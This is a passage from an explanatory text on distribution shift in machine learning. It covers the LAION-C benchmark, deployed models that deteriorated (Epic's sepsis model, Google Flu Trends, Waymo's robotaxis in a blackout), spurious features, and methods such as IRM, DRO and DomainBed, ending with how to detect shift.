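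Varied training data is probably still a large part of the explanation, because training on blurred photographs is a good way to make a model reliable on them. But varied data protects against the changes it includes, and a high score on an old test does not show how a web-trained model will handle something new.

### LAION-C and the scores since 2025

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test this. They invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another covers it with small stickers cut from other images, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares like a chessboard. They applied each distortion at five strengths to images from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs, so random guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

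| Classifier | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model tested | 67.5% |
| Best human results | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 50.2% |
| Average human | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

This is a change from earlier studies, which found people far ahead of machines on distorted images, but the gains vary by type of distortion. EVA-G beat the best human result by 34 points on the chessboard distortion and 41 points on images covered with geometric shapes, but fell short by 9 points on mosaics and 8 on images broken up by digital glitches. Models and people also tended to fail on different images. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise some heavily covered objects from the background still visible, which would help less if an object appeared in an unusual place.

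The distortions seem to be unfamiliar as well as difficult. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). Low scores could also result from distortions destroying the information in an image, but when Li and colleagues trained one model on the distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most images still contained enough information to classify them.

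LAION-C also gives some evidence on whether web data prepares a model for changes it has not seen. Two mid-sized networks of similar design had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (85.4% and 85.5%). The one first trained as a CLIP model on LAION scored 36.4% on LAION-C, compared with 47.1% for the one first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The networks also differed in other ways, such as how finely they divide up an image, and both had further training on ImageNet, which may have reduced the CLIP model's robustness. Still, this comparison showed no advantage from varied web data, and a large one should have been visible.

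Results on artificial distortions don't show how these models would perform at a new hospital or in a later year. The table also probably understates what the best systems of 2026 could do, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and their makers have replaced them several times since.

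## Deterioration of systems in use

ImageNet-C and LAION-C measure how a model copes with changes that researchers choose. A system in use faces whatever changes happen to occur, and its performance may decline as a result. Deterioration is a loss over time, when the same model in the same setting makes more errors than it used to:

deterioration = R(f, Q later) − R(f, Q at the start)

Instacart's fall from 93% to 61% is a clear case of deterioration, because the company compared results from the same model in the same stores, using the same measure, before and after customers began to stockpile.

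Other problems can look like deterioration to the people using a system. Suppose a developer reports an error rate of 8% and a hospital measures 17%. If the hospital would also have measured 17% on the first day, the model never worked well there and has not deteriorated. If the rate was 8% until a software update put a blood value in the wrong field, the data feed is faulty, and repairing it should return the rate to 8%. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn that even routine updates to a hospital's records software can change what a variable means.

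The recorded answers used to judge a model can change too. Finlayson and colleagues note that payment rules in American healthcare led hospitals to document more sepsis. A model judged against those records could appear to miss more cases even if the patients were the same. Showing that a model has deteriorated therefore requires an early and a late measurement that use the same definition of the correct answer.

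### Epic's sepsis model before the pandemic

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

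Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about 12%, involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

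This was not deterioration, because nobody had shown that the model had ever worked well at Michigan. Differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's may not explain the whole gap either. Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so a model could do well by predicting what doctors had already begun to suspect. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought Epic had answered a less useful question.

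Later results suggest that the model's performance depends heavily on the hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems that had moved to Epic's second version. The old model kept running silently, and its AUC on patients from 2023 to 2025 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Even the lowest figure is slightly above Michigan's earlier 0.63, so there is no sign of a general collapse with age. But the two studies defined sepsis differently, so their results can't be compared precisely.

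Measured performance also depends on what is counted. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the second version had an AUC of 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once, but 0.76 when each prediction counted separately. Comparing an old per-visit figure with a new per-prediction figure would make an unchanged model appear to have declined steeply.

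### The alerts of April 2020

Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, who include the chair of the committee that made the decision, attribute the false alerts to dataset shift. Fever, which had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, was now often a sign of Covid-19.

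In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The table compares the week that began three weeks before each hospital's first case with the week that began three weeks after it.

| Daily figures for all 24 hospitals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
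| Patients with an alert | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

The model's behaviour changed less than the doubled share of patients with alerts suggests, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of the missing patients were unlikely to trigger an alert. If none of them would have triggered one, the cancellations alone would have raised the share to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), and additional alerts would account for the rise from 14% to 21%.

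Nobody checked whether the new alerts were correct. Over a quarter of Covid-19 patients admitted in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so some of the alerts may have identified patients who needed urgent attention. An accurate alert could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis.

The events of 2020 therefore fit the definition of deterioration much better than the poor results of 2018 and 2019 do, because the patients had changed while the setting stayed the same. The change was probably a mixture of covariate shift, since the remaining patients were sicker, and concept shift, since a fever meant something different. But the evidence that accuracy fell is the judgement of clinicians, who were well placed to notice, rather than a measured error rate. The model was also already inaccurate at Michigan, where seven out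 of eight alerts had been false before the pandemic.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate what proportion of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), arrive about two weeks late. Google found search terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with past CDC figures, then used current searches for those terms to estimate the current figure.

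In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimates were more than double the CDC's. According to David Lazer, a political scientist who studied the failure, Google's estimate at that winter's peak was 130% higher than the CDC's. BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* quotes his team's finding that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, the estimates would have been too high in about 54 of those weeks.

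In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) proposed two causes. They called the first "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge collection of data can replace traditional measurement. Google had compared about 50 million search terms with only 1,152 CDC data points, so many terms could match by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, follow the flu figures closely because both peak in winter. Google removed such terms by hand, but the first version still missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began in spring. This failure was not deterioration, because the model had partly been detecting winter from the beginning.

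The second proposed cause was Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 the company began to suggest more search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead people with a cold to search for flu. The same number of flu searches would then correspond to less flu, which is concept shift. This would be real deterioration rather than the effect of a faulty feed, because the search engine was working as Google intended.

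A rival explanation is that alarming news coverage prompted healthy people to look up flu in the winter of 2012–13. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but it does not explain errors that began well over a year earlier. Their own explanation fits the timing better, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, because Google had not published the full list of search terms and nobody could rerun those two years with the old search engine.

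Whatever its cause, the error was easy to correct because it persisted. If the estimates have been twice the CDC's figures for a month, halving the next one should remove most of the error. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the delayed CDC data and continually recalibrating gave better estimates than either source alone. Flu Trends overestimated for two years even though it had a steady supply of correct figures two weeks late, far more feedback than Hand's bank had on its two-year loans.

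### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo operates driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the reply.

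The cars managed well for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and replies slowed. Some cars waited for replies at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) report *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only 829 cars there, so each stopped about twice on average. The stops also include ordinary traffic delays, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The stops still did serious harm. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars in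 at least 63 instances, and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a 53-minute wait in one case.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests for help caused a backlog. The company had introduced these checks during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current fleet size.

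This is mainly a failure of independence. Suppose that each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time. If their needs are independent, about eight cars need help at any moment and the number almost never exceeds 20, so a team of 20 remote workers is enough. Now suppose that a blackout occurs for one hour in every thousand, and that 25% of the cars need help during the blackout and 0.975% at other times. Each car still needs help 1% of the time overall, but during the blackout 200 cars are waiting for 20 people. Testing one car at a time, however thoroughly, would not reveal this problem.

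The distribution of inputs had also changed, since dark signals are normally rare. Another possibility is that each crossing became harder. The trouble began at about sunset, and the cars may have requested help more often at unlit intersections after dark. Waymo's published figures don't rule this out, and at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car.

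Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This gives the model an input it had lacked, much as adding the month helps a shop predict its sales of sun cream. The company has also set up an internal alarm so that it can respond when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase.

### Slow ageing

The power cut disrupted Waymo's service within hours. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for slower deterioration, using 32 data sets that covered several years without abrupt changes. They trained four common kinds of model on each data set, from a linear regression to a neural network, giving 128 combinations of model and data.

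They then simulated deployment 20,000 times. Each time they chose a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random later date. They measured ageing with a ratio:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at the time of training

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. In some, the error rose gradually. In others, it was stable for a year or more and then rose sharply. In still others, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew.

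The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 32 data sets, 15 cover flight delays at different airports, 11 cover share prices, four cover waiting times at hospital clinics, and two cover the temperature and humidity in Basel. The airport and share data sets are not independent, because a storm or a market crash affects many of them together. The paper also doesn't state how large an increase counts as degradation.

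Another weakness of the ratio is that it compares two periods instead of an old model with a new one. Suppose a share price rises from $50 to $100 and a model's predictions are always off by 1%. The error grows from $0.50 to $1, so the squared error quadruples, although the model is as accurate as before in percentage terms. A newly trained model that was also off by 1% would have the same squared error at the higher price. Random starting dates do not remove this effect if prices generally rise over time.

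Results from Vela and colleagues support the conclusion that the amount of visible drift in the data is a poor guide to how much a model deteriorates. On the same weather data, a neural network deteriorated after a year while a linear model stayed accurate. They also conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, which can't be strictly right, because a fixed model has a fixed expected error on a fixed distribution. If that error rises, the distribution must have changed, even if a graph of the data doesn't show it.

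A model's performance can decline slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in its original period. The loss was noticeable but moderate for a gap of roughly nine years. The hospital was not using the model in the meantime, so the result does not show how staff would have adapted to it.

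### Systems that held up

Some models have kept working fairly well through large changes. One team built a sepsis alert for an emergency department using visits from 2006 to 2008, then evaluated it on 93,733 visits from April 2009 to June 2010, a period that included the swine flu pandemic. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that the alert found 76.4% of sepsis cases, slightly short of the team's aim of 80%, and wrongly flagged 4.7% of other patients. At about 205 visits a day, that is roughly ten false alerts a day, within the team's limit of 15.

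The model used only blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white blood cell count. Swine flu and Covid-19 both cause fever, so a pandemic that brings in many feverish patients does not necessarily make a sepsis model fail. The comparison with Michigan is limited, however, because swine flu filled far fewer hospital beds than Covid-19 and the team was evaluating its own model.

Kelly and colleagues' breast-screening system still ranked women well on newer mammograms, even though its threshold was out of date. Epic's second sepsis model has done better than the first at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But Epic's customers had tuned it to their own patients, and the study began as soon as each one started using it, so it is too early to tell how well the model will perform over time.

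Published cases probably overstate how often systems deteriorate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems in use deteriorate badly, and that people publish reports on half of these but on only 1% of the 900 stable ones. The published cases will then include 50 failures and nine successes, a failure rate of about 85% when the true rate is 10%. The WILDS collection has a similar bias towards losses in performance.

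Some failures also go unnoticed. Nurses complained that Michigan's model sent too many alerts, but a model that misses more patients interrupts them less and may attract no complaints. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* observes that researchers have evaluated most clinical risk models on past records and know much less about how these models perform in live use. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, and most have not published measurements of how it performs on their patients.

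## Learning relationships that stay the same

A hospital that tests its model can still get a misleading result if the test cases share a quirk of the training cases. A spurious feature predicts the answer throughout the source data, including any test set drawn from it, so a model that relies on such a feature can score very well.

### X-rays that revealed their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was marked on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners,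 which staff used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher score probably came from telling the two sources apart. About 91% of their pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of their images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so a program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained only to identify the source, was right on more than 99.9% of these images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right helped, but most other parts of the image were enough by themselves.

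The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled AUC was an overestimate of the network's ability, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that it read X-rays worse there.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the spurious feature did harm. Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each source and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied each source's share of the cases.

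| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the usual test and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about ±0.09. But the pattern is the same whichever source had more cases.

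### Underspecification

In the X-ray study, the usual test favoured the wrong model. A test can also fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. Suppose that every cow in the source data stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that recognises the animals' shapes and a network that recognises the backgrounds will both score 100%, however large the test set from that source is. Testing them on photographs of cows on beaches would reveal the difference.

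This problem is usually called underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Training is underspecified if it can produce models that perform equally well on the source's test set but differently under shift. The tumour classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested look like an example, since models with about the same accuracy at the source hospitals differed widely in accuracy at a new one.

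When both rules fit the data, there is some reason to expect a model to learn the worse one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that training methods tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits, and a large patch of green is easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

### The argument for invariance

Developers can try to avoid both problems by using data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. The argument has three premises:

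1. Some relation between inputs and answers is the same in every environment where people will use the model.
2. The training data come from several environments that differ enough to reveal which relations change.
3. A relation that is the same in all the training environments will also be the same in new ones.

If all three are true, a model restricted to the stable relations should keep working when it moves.

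Causal reasoning supports the premise that a stable relation exists. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, x₁ is a cause of the quantity y that the model predicts, and x₂ is an effect of it:

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + a little more noise

Let x₁ and the noise in y both have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in a second, while the noise in x₂ has a variance of 1 in both. The best prediction of y from both inputs is 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂ in the first environment and 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ in the second. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁ in both, so a developer can identify the stable relation by comparing the environments.

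A rule that keeps only that relation, and so uses x₁ alone, has a mean squared error of 10 in the lower-variance environment, compared with 0.9 for the rule that uses both inputs. But if the instrument that measures x₂ breaks and always reads zero, the error of the two-input rule rises to about 18, while the error with x₁ alone stays at 10.

Whether the environments differ enough depends on how people collect the data. The makers of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, had samples from different writers but shuffled them, so any two parts of the collection differ only by chance. Dividing data by an arbitrary variable can also create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

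The step from the training environments to new ones is the weakest part of the argument. If cows wore yellow ear tags in every country the photographs came from, the tags would look as stable in the data as the shape of the animal.

### Invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits

In the example with x₁ and x₂, a developer could simply drop an input. The pixels of a photograph do not separate so neatly into causes and effects, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method called invariant risk minimisation, or IRM. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. With Pₑ for the distribution in training environment e, the objective is to

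minimise Σₑ R(w∘Φ, Pₑ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

Checking that condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier in each environment for every Φ under consideration. The practical version lets Φ produce the final score, fixes w at 1, and minimises

Σₑ [ R(Φ, Pₑ) + λ × (slope of R(w × Φ, Pₑ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope measures how much multiplying all the model's scores by slightly more than 1 would change the loss in an environment. It is zero in every environment only if making the scores slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any of them. The number λ sets how much weight the slope gets relative to ordinary error.

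To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that a classifier using only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label for 80% of digits in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment.

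A calculation with two simple rules shows how the penalty works. Colour alone is right for 85% of the training digits overall. A rule that states 85% confidence is too sure of itself in one environment and not sure enough in the other, so both slopes differ from zero. Shape alone is right 75% of the time in both, so its slopes are zero. With the usual logarithmic loss, the values are:

| Rule | Loss, summed over both environments | Squared slopes, summed |
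|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.85 | 0.015 |
| Shape only | 1.12 | 0 |

Ordinary training minimises only the loss, so it favours colour. Any λ above about 19 favours shape instead. The actual experiment used a λ of about 91,000, which came from a random search over 50 settings, according to *Fishr* (2021). λ presumably had to be this large because a rule that uses shape and a little colour has much smaller slopes.

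| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came close to the result for grey digits, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. But the task was designed to satisfy all three premises, and small changes to it can remove the benefit. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a different set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways, and found it no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version failed on variants of the original task, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

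### Training for the worst group

If developers already know which feature is spurious, they can use that knowledge directly. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of the training distribution. In the version that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied, the developer divides the training data into groups g and looks for the model f that will

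minimise the largest of the group risks R(f, P_g)

Minimizing the loss on the worst group protects against any change in the mix of groups, because the average loss over a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group. During training, each group has a weight that grows while the model's loss on that group is high, and cases from heavily weighted groups change the model more.

One test, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The groups are the four combinations of bird type and background.

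DRO often does little for a large network with standard settings. Such a network can classify every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones, so its loss is already close to zero in every group and DRO has almost nothing to minimise. On another test, in which a network judges whether a celebrity's hair is blond, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and DRO.

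Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by adding a much stronger penalty on large weights. The two training methods then balanced the groups differently. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training did poorly on the rare group and had a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%, while DRO reached 84.6%. A further adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n training cases, where C is a constant chosen by the developer. This makes training focus more on small groups, where good results on the training cases are least likely to carry over to new ones.

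The next table gives the results with each method tuned separately. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws from every group equally often. In the third test, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

| Test | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | DRO |
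|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling, which is simpler, produced much of the gain on the two image tests. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because the network fitted the rare group closely at the expense of other groups.

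DRO needs groups in which the spurious feature fails. Waterbirds had such groups because a few waterbirds appeared on land. If the groups in Colored MNIST are the two training environments, colour matches the label for at least 80% of digits in any mixture of them, so DRO does not discourage the use of colour. IRM is more ambitious. It is intended to use the difference between the two environments' match rates, 80% and 90%, to infer that the rate could fall to 10%.

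### Average and worst-case accuracy

DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.5 points and raised accuracy on the worst group by almost 28 points. Some loss of average accuracy is hard to avoid, because the background helps to classify most of the pictures, as x₂ helped to predict y until the instrument broke.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the target. Take a simplified case with one common group and one rare group. Ordinary training gives 99% accuracy on the common group and 64% on the rare one, and DRO gives 94% and 91%. If the rare group makes up 5% of cases, ordinary training is better overall, at 97.3% against 93.9%. The two are equal when the rare group's share reaches

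(99 − 94) / [(99 − 94) + (91 − 64)] = 5/32, or about 16%

and DRO is better above that. A developer who expects the mix to stay the same therefore has to justify DRO by the importance of errors on the rare group. This may be easy if the group consists of patients whose disease the model would otherwise miss.

### The DomainBed comparison

The evidence most awkward for IRM came from two of its inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a program for comparing training methods under identical conditions. It is meant for the setting, described in Tamang and colleagues' survey, where the developer has no access to data from the target. The original version compared nine methods, including ordinary training, IRM and DRO, on seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, paintings, cartoons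 and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks.

Every method has settings such as λ, and they compared three ways of choosing them:

| Cases used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all collections | IRM, all collections | DRO, all collections | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
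|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out cases from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three choices of hidden environment, so they are not comparable with the original results. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however its settings were chosen.

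The last two columns suggest why IRM had looked so much better in its own paper. It had a large advantage only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by testing them on the hidden environment. Settings that let the model use colour score better on held-out cases from the training environments, because colour predicts the label there. A developer who had labelled cases from the target could choose better settings, but could also train on those cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

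Ordinary training also did better than in earlier publications. On the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the improvement came from a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Randomly changing the colours, for example, makes colour less useful as a clue. They acknowledged that other methods might improve with the same treatment.

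The best defence of IRM is that DomainBed hardly tested what IRM was designed for. In six of the seven collections, the style of the images changes but the correct answers probably don't, so a model has less to gain from searching for stable relations. Colored MNIST is the exception, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge. The results also may not be exactly reproducible, because *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) notes that the settings tried in the published code differ from those behind the published results. This doesn't show that the results were wrong, and the differences between methods were small anyway.

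### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each training environment. In the paper's mathematical model, an input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to the label depends on the environment. If the input is a linear combination of these features, IRM with a linear representation finds the best invariant rule when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, or an equal number, the solution relies on environmental features.

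A small example shows why the count matters. Let grass and blue sky be two environmental features that indicate "cow", with these strengths:

| Environment | Grass | Sky | Grass + sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training environment B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New environment | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each feature's strength varies between A and B, but their sum is equally informative in both, so a method that looks for stable relations will accept it. In the new environment, the sum's relation to the label is reversed. A third training environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would have exposed the problem. Real photographs may have hundreds of environmental features, while each collection in DomainBed has only a handful of environments.

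Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a non-linear model can nearly minimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant rule in the training environments. Sufficiently far from those environments, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features' correlation with the label reverses there, its accuracy is close to zero.

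The theorem shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had derived their own requirement for many environments in the linear case, but they called it pessimistic because two were enough in the digit experiment. But that experiment had only one environmental feature, colour, so it is weak evidence about photographs. The proofs by Rosenfeld and colleagues are a stronger objection than the DomainBed scores because they hold however well the method is tuned.

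### Retraining the last layer

Another response is to retrain only the last layer of a neural network, which weights the features computed by the earlier layers, instead of searching for an invariant representation. A network trained on Waterbirds may have learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds but give backgrounds too much weight. A developer can then retrain the last layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. Because the background doesn't predict the label in these images, the new weights should favour the bird. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson reported in 2022 that this could match more elaborate methods on tests of spurious features.

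If that is right, ordinary training is less damaging than the worst-group scores suggest, because it learns the useful features even when it uses them badly. The method still requires someone to know the spurious feature and find examples where that feature doesn't predict the label. It also can't supply a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

It is unclear whether special training methods are still worthwhile now that large pretrained models are available. The DomainBed comparison can't answer this, because its main network, ResNet-50, was trained on far less varied data than a model such as CLIP. Testing CLIP on the same image collections wouldn't answer it either, because CLIP's web data probably included cartoons and sketches like those in the collections.

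Pretraining alone did not prevent the failures in this section, however. The X-ray and Waterbirds networks had trained on ImageNet first, and the MultiNLI model was BERT, which Google had trained on a large body of text. All three learned spurious features from the smaller data sets used to adapt them. A larger model adapted to the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH could still reduce its training error by recognising where each image came from.

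## Detecting shift

A network that can tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's may read them badly, but the same ability is useful for monitoring. If a program can tell this year's X-rays from last year's, the inputs have changed. Developers can make this comparison without labels, but it doesn't show whether a diagnostic model now makes more mistakes or what caused the change. They normally need labels to measure performance, and they need records of how the data reached the model to find the cause.

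Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, keep tests of the data separate from tests of performance:

- Data test: is p₀ ≠ p₁?
- Performance test: is M₀ − M₁ > τ?

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions before and after deployment, M is a measure such as accuracy, and τ is the largest loss that users will tolerate. A shift is harmful if it causes a loss greater than τ. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

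### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same distribution. When each input is a single number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can be used. It measures the largest gap, at any value, between the share of old inputs below that value and the share of new ones. Photographs require other methods because each one has thousands of pixels.

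One is a kernel test, which has three steps:

1. Choose a kernel, a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. A common choice is exp(−distance² / σ), where σ sets how quickly it falls.
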